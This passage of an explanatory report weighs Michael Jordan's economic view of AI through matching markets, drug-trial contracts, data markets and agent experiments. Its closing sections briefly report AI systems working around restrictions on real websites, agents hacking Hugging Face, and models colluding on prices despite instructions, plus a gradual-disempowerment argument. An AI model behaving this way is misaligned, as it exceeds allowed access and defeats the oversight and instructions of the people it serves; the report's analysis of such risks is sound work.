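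The standard of comparison is also lenient, because it is the worst of an employer's stable matches. An example with three employers shows why the method cannot guarantee employers their best stable match. Employer 1 likes worker A most, employer 2 likes B and employer 3 likes C, and matching them this way is stable. But employer 3 wrongly believes that A is better than C and makes A an offer. A drops employer 1, who turns to B. B drops employer 2, who turns to A, and A drops employer 3. Employer 3 ends up with C, its true favourite, and never discovers its mistake because it never works with A. As a result, the other two employers keep their second choices.

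The platform can avoid this by making every employer try every worker a set number of times before it matches them for good. Choosing that number well requires knowing the smallest relevant difference in quality beforehand, which Liu and colleagues don't consider plausible.

The model captures one of Jordan's main ideas, since its platform coordinates everyone using rankings alone, without learning how much anyone values anything. But it has no prices, so a half-empty restaurant cannot offer a discount. It also replaces the recommendation systems in Jordan's two-way market with fixed rankings, and it assumes that an employer's tastes never change, whereas the tastes of Jordan's drivers do.

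The theorem shows that researchers can analyse learning and competition together, and that doing so reveals problems, such as the trap in the example, that they would not find by studying either one alone. It doesn't show that such a market would work for a city's drivers, since the only experiments were small simulations. It also doesn't show that AI researchers should give up other aims. The same procedure would apply whether the employers were people or machines that think like people.

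Other researchers had already combined bandit learning with matching markets, including Sanmay Das and Emir Kamenica in a 2005 study of dating markets in which both sides are unsure what they want. Jordan and his colleagues then studied markets without a central platform in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020). Later papers include *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025) and *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026), and some researchers now study markets that change over time.

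### Trials of useless drugs

The guarantee for the freelancing market assumes that employers rank workers by their honest scores. Liu and colleagues show that an employer gains little by ranking them differently if only one stable matching exists. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues consider a participant with much more to gain, a drug company that knows its drug doesn't work.

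Suppose a regulator approves any drug that passes a statistical test, and the test passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. A trial costs $10 million. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, which is less than the cost of the trial, so it won't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million, a gain of $40 million after paying for the trial. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and every drug enters a trial, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger reward gives companies a reason to submit useless drugs.

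Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator offer a menu of contracts. The company picks one and then pays for the trial. The contract states how much profit the company may earn from the drug for each possible trial result. A contract can go on the menu only if a useless drug would earn the company, on average, no more than the trial costs.

If a trial costs $10 million, one contract might let the company earn up to $200 million if its drug passes a test that a useless drug would pass 5% of the time. Another might allow up to $1 billion, with a test that a useless drug would pass 1% of the time. Under either contract, a useless drug earns at most $10 million on average, so its maker can at best break even. A company with an effective drug and a large market will choose the stricter test because it expects to pass and wants the higher limit. The regulator doesn't need to know how large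 the market is or whether the drug works. A company that understates its market to get an easier test also lowers its own profit limit.

The profit allowed by such a contract, divided by the cost of the trial, is what statisticians call an "e-value", a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most one when the drug is useless. It works like a bet at fair odds, since someone betting on a false claim cannot expect to win money.

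Bates and colleagues prove that a menu of contracts gives the regulator the best possible worst case if and only if no contract on it lets a company expect to profit from a useless drug. The worst case is a world in which nearly every drug is useless. In that world, a menu that breaks this condition does harm on balance, while one that meets it does none. If the public benefit of effective drugs rises in proportion to the profit allowed, the best menu contains every contract that meets the condition.

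They also apply the reasoning to simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. The table gives the expected profit from putting a useless drug through trials that cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Chance of approval | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
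| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The usual requirement of two trials deters companies from seeking approval for useless drugs except in extreme cases, but the loosest rule doesn't. That rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though the agency approved Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

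Andrew Lo, one of the commentators on the 2018 essay, had argued with two co-authors for significance thresholds between 1% and 30%, depending on the type of drug. Bates and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how companies would respond. The objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out every loose threshold. Their own formula sets the safe threshold at the cost of the trials divided by the profit from approval. If trials cost $300 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company couldn't expect to profit from testing a useless drug even at a 30% threshold. The economist Aleksey Tetenov had used similar reasoning in 2016 and found that 15% was safe for an average drug.

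The model assumes that companies know whether their drugs work, which they seldom do. The FDA calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, so it probably overstates the temptation. The full menu would also require someone to limit drug companies' profits, which the FDA doesn't do. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) returns to a regulator that simply approves or denies, and considers companies that care about risk as well as average profit. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists other extensions, including one with several companies.

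### Selling data

In 2019, Jordan called for regulation of markets without naming a rule. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules for platforms that give users a service, collect their data and sell it to a third party such as an advertiser. In the paper's model, more competition between platforms raises total welfare and helps the buyer of the data, but does not necessarily help users. A ban on selling data is best for users only if every platform can cover its costs without such sales. If some cannot, a ban drives them out and users lose their services. Users then do better under a rule that makes platforms add random noise to the data before selling it. They do better still if the regulator bans sales by the platforms that don't need the money and requires noise from the rest, though it would have to find out which platforms need the money.

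## The argument since 2025 and how its claims have held up

Jordan (2025) restated his case for economics in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, using the contracts for drug trials and the model of data markets as examples in a broader argument. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI, humble genius* (2025), he acknowledged that Silicon Valley associates the word "collectivist" with socialism, but he wanted to reclaim it as a technical term. He added "economic" because he thought economics was the critical missing ingredient.

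Jordan still holds that markets are intelligent and still wants economics to be an equal partner of computer science and statistics. He now describes the partnership as three styles of thinking. For example, storing and searching a hospital's patient records takes computational thinking. Estimating how a patient who isn't in the records will respond to a treatment takes inferential thinking. Economic thinking is needed if a drug company supplies some of the records and profits from the answer, because someone has to ask which records it held back.

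Universities already combine computation, inference and economics in pairs. Machine learning joins computation and inference, econometrics joins economics and inference, and algorithmic game theory joins computation and economics. Jordan wants a curriculum that joins all three. In a post on an econometrics blog, *The Stat / Econ / Computer Science Interface*, Diebold (2025) called Jordan's paper "VERY important" but did not test its argument.

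### Language models and uncertainty

The rejoinder came out three years before ChatGPT, so Jordan later had to fit large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, into his argument. He argues that it is as valid to compare such a model to a culture as to a person. Like a culture, the model stores stories, opinions and abstractions. It learned them from the writing of a vast number of people, so anyone who consults it is indirectly consulting those people.

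The comparison explains where a model's abilities come from better than it predicts what the model will do. People also get much of what they know from culture, as Jordan stresses, yet they still act on their own. The comparison also fits "recycled intelligence" better than it fits programs like AlphaGo, which can find moves that no person has recorded.

The other new theme is uncertainty. Jordan argues that a language model's statements of high confidence largely copy how people express confidence. The model also doesn't track the age or source of its data, which was the problem with the ultrasound. He doesn't expect language models to be trustworthy for high-stakes decisions until their designers make uncertainty a central concern.

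Jordan and his colleagues have developed a partial remedy, prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of real measurements to correct a model's answers. He explained why it is needed in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). When his team used 200 million protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold to test whether two properties of proteins are associated, they got a wrong answer with a very narrow margin of error.

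Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts that 40% of a million proteins have some property. With so many proteins, the usual margin of error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers then test 500 of the proteins, picked at random, in the laboratory and find that the model wrongly reported the property in 8% of them and missed it in 2%. They therefore lower the estimate by six points, to 34%. The margin of error is now about 2.7 points, nearly all of it from the small number of tests. With the 500 tests alone, it would have been about 4.2 points.

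This method fits Jordan's views on local knowledge, since a hospital can correct a general model with measurements it doesn't share. It is among the most practical parts of the 2025 programme, though it is statistical and doesn't require a market.

Jordan connects uncertainty to economics with an example about foraging. In it, 30 mice share a maze with 60 pieces of food on the left and 30 on the right. A mouse on its own should always go left. But if all 30 go left, each gets two pieces and the food on the right goes uneaten. If each mouse goes left two-thirds of the time, about 20 go left and 10 go right, and everyone gets about three pieces. Real mice often split their visits this way, even when they are alone and it looks like a mistake.

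Free choice works for the mice without a planner or prices, but it would not work on the road to the airport. Drivers who chose freely there also spread out until both routes were equally good, but they gained nothing from the highway. An extra driver slows everybody else on the road, while an extra mouse only takes food that the others would have eaten.

### United Masters

In 2019 Jordan offered no evidence that new markets for music would create jobs. His example in 2025 is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and brands. One recommendation system suggests songs to listeners, and others help brands find music that suits their image and target audience. A brand pays the artist when it uses a song. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and may approach the artist themselves.

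Jordan reports that United Masters has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that the NBA and Bose, among others, use their music. He presents the company as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. He sits on its board and consulted on the design of its market.

The 1.5 million figure counts musicians who signed up. It doesn't show how many of them earn anything, or whether they would have earned less elsewhere, so it is poor evidence about jobs. The design does address one difficulty in the 2019 proposal: a better match with listeners helps musicians only if somebody pays, and here brands do. But brands often use music to promote themselves, so much of the money probably still comes from marketing, which Jordan had blamed for distorting the big platforms, though more of it may now reach the artist.

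### The Turing test and abstract reasoning

Jordan predicted that people selling AI would soon announce that they had solved the Turing test. The strongest early evidence that a program had passed came instead from two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person.

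Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and in 36% without that character. Random guessing would have given a program about 50%, so GPT-4.5 in character seemed more human to the judges than the real people did. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% with the character and 38% without. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, which shows that the judges could usually spot a weak imitation.

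The gap between 73% and 36% supports Jordan's complaint that the test rewards fakery, because the model was the same and the main difference was the character it played. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One judge chose a witness because its error seemed human.

Researchers have since run the Turing test in other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a machine passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which participants still sometimes mistook models for humans. Jordan doesn't dispute that machines can pass. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that language models had in some ways solved the old AI problem, if one defines it as narrowly as the Turing test does.

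In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, according to *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026). His former colleague Yann LeCun joked that an AI that still couldn't drive was an odd sort of superintelligence.

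Such results have made Jordan's 2018 forecast, that computers would not match people in abstract reasoning for the foreseeable future, out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and a system that can settle it is reasoning abstractly by any useful standard.

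Jordan's forecast was about real-world situations, where the evidence is more mixed. Kelly and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that models were still inconsistent on questions that are easy for people. This inconsistency matters to anyone designing a medical system, and it supports Jordan's emphasis on uncertainty. It doesn't show that his forecast was right, because people also make mistakes on easy questions.

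Jordan continued to doubt that AI would progress rapidly. According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he opened a Paris conference in February 2025 with a talk in which he called the plan to gather all human knowledge into one superintelligent system "nonsense" and said that the race to build the biggest language model was "not feasible". In May 2026 he called AGI a "PR term" and said that AI would make mathematicians faster without putting them out of work. By that autumn, models were also solving major mathematical problems themselves.

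Jordan's better argument against the all-knowing machine doesn't depend on machines reasoning badly. He repeated it a week after the news about Riemann, in a podcast summarized in Schrepel's *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*. He sees little sense in one model "sitting on a hill knowing everything", since people keep much of what they know to themselves, to protect their privacy or an edge over competitors. The proofs don't weaken this argument, because nobody can work out how many tables a restaurant has free tonight from the public axioms that mathematicians use to derive theorems.

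### Teams of agents and markets of agents

In an October 2026 lecture, LSE's *A collectivist, economic perspective on AI* (2026), Jordan argued for considering AI on two levels at once, the single machine and the network of people, machines and institutions in which it operates. Groups of machines produced some of the year's most impressive mathematics. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof.

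These teams support Jordan's belief in collectives more than his belief in markets. They resemble firms, the solid green areas that Simon's Martian saw, because a person or a company set the goal and directed the work. Prices are most useful when participants want different things and have reasons to hide what they know. A company whose agents all work on one task can usually have them share their results instead of using prices. Jordan's case for markets is much stronger when agents work for different people.

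*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment called Project Swap, in which AI agents traded books for 201 people. The trades scored 0.55 by the participants' own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. The agents' imprecise knowledge of what people wanted accounted for 85% of the shortfall. This supports Jordan's claim that preferences are hard for a computer to know, and it suggests that handing the choice to a personal agent doesn't remove the problem.

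In another experiment, Project Deal, the same bicycle sold for $65 when Anthropic's Opus model did the selling and for $38 when its weaker Haiku model did. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. This is a difficulty for Jordan because his two-way markets rely on people turning down bad offers and going elsewhere, and a seller who doesn't notice getting $27 less has no reason to do either.

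Chen and colleagues also ran their own simulation, in which Claude agents, acting for clients, traded contracts on whether datasets would be released. A sponsor spent a fixed budget on gathering news, keeping trade going and reviewing how the contracts should pay out. Designing these functions and the trading rule together raised the market's overall score by 79% compared with tuning each one separately.

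Small changes in the rules had large effects. When the sponsor paid for each news report, the program gathering news flooded the market with repeats, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Paying only for new evidence avoided this, but it also seems to have favoured people with better agents. In the runs where Claude models read the news, clients with the stronger model made 12.5 units more profit per episode than clients with the weaker one under this rule. When the sponsor paid for each report, the gap was 2.9 units, too small to distinguish from zero.

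The simulation is good evidence for Jordan's view that market design is an engineering problem worth solving, though it doesn't test a real market. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which language models tacitly colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh say it is still an open question which institutions such markets would need.

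### Whether markets will go on serving people

Jordan wrote in 2025 that social intelligence "can be naturally aligned with human welfare". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the main reason to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies have served people partly because they needed people to do the work. If machines do it better and more cheaply, that reason weakens, and people could lose influence without any machine seizing power.

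A market can work well by its own standards while this happens. If a machine does an hour's work for $2, no employer needs to pay a person $20 for it. Prices then direct goods to whoever can still pay. The cleaner who could not afford the highway toll at least had wages, whereas someone without wages or savings could not bid for anything.

Jordan's own account of data markets depends on the same kind of need. He expects platforms to protect privacy because users would otherwise leave and take their data with them. But if a platform could get equally useful data from machines, it would have less reason to offer users anything.

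Jordan worries about the distribution of power. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that relations between labour and capital concerned him more than a machine deciding to take over, and he told Thriving on Overload that a few people might gain immense power along with the data. His remedy is to pay people for what they contribute, including their data. That works only while someone with money values their contributions. He also expects people to stay "in the driver's seat" for quite a while, because he doesn't think they will tolerate computers taking over things that really matter.

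A stronger reply, reconstructed here and not Jordan's own, would start from the word "can". Markets serve people when the rules give people something to bargain with, and wages are only one possibility. A government could give everyone a share in the companies that own the machines, much as a city could give every driver the same allowance of road credits. People's wants would then still shape the market even if nobody needed their work. But this alignment would come from a political decision and would not be natural. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that governments have served people partly because they needed people's taxes and labour.

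Even a well-designed market doesn't determine what a single capable AI system will do. Jordan calls "AI safety" a buzzword and thinks safety is a property of the whole system. For example, he credits the fall in plane crashes to autopilots with human pilots ready to step in. He doesn't think engineers need to understand everything inside a neural network, as long as its behaviour is predictable enough to plan around. A bank could explain a refused loan by showing the applicant 50 similar people and which of them got loans.

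The autopilot example makes combining people and machines look easier than it usually is. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Recent AI systems are also less predictable than autopilots. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Better prices would not have prevented these actions, though Anthropic considered their impact minimal.

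Jordan blamed "bad engineering practices" for a similar case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He is right that the people running such tests are responsible for containing them. But chemical engineers can contain a reaction because they know a lot about how the chemicals behave. Jordan had admitted in 2025 that "we are winging it" and that AI has no equivalent of the equations behind older branches of engineering.

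Jordan is less persuasive about more powerful systems. Discussing the idea that many copies of an artificial brain could combine into something far more capable, he told Machine Learning Street Talk, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." He worried that such talk demoralizes young people who want to build useful things, which may be true but isn't evidence about the danger.

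Jordan's work on drug trials suggests a better answer. In 2025 he extended it to self-driving vehicles, proposing that a regulator offer manufacturers a menu of tests and permitted profits. Applying it to general AI systems is this report's reconstruction. Under such a menu, a company could not expect to profit from submitting an unsafe system, just as a drug company could not expect to profit from submitting a useless drug. But the rule limits only the company's profit, and the harm from an unsafe system could be far larger than that profit. The rule would also apply too late to prevent incidents like those at Anthropic, which happened during testing and internal use, before the company would have needed approval to sell anything.
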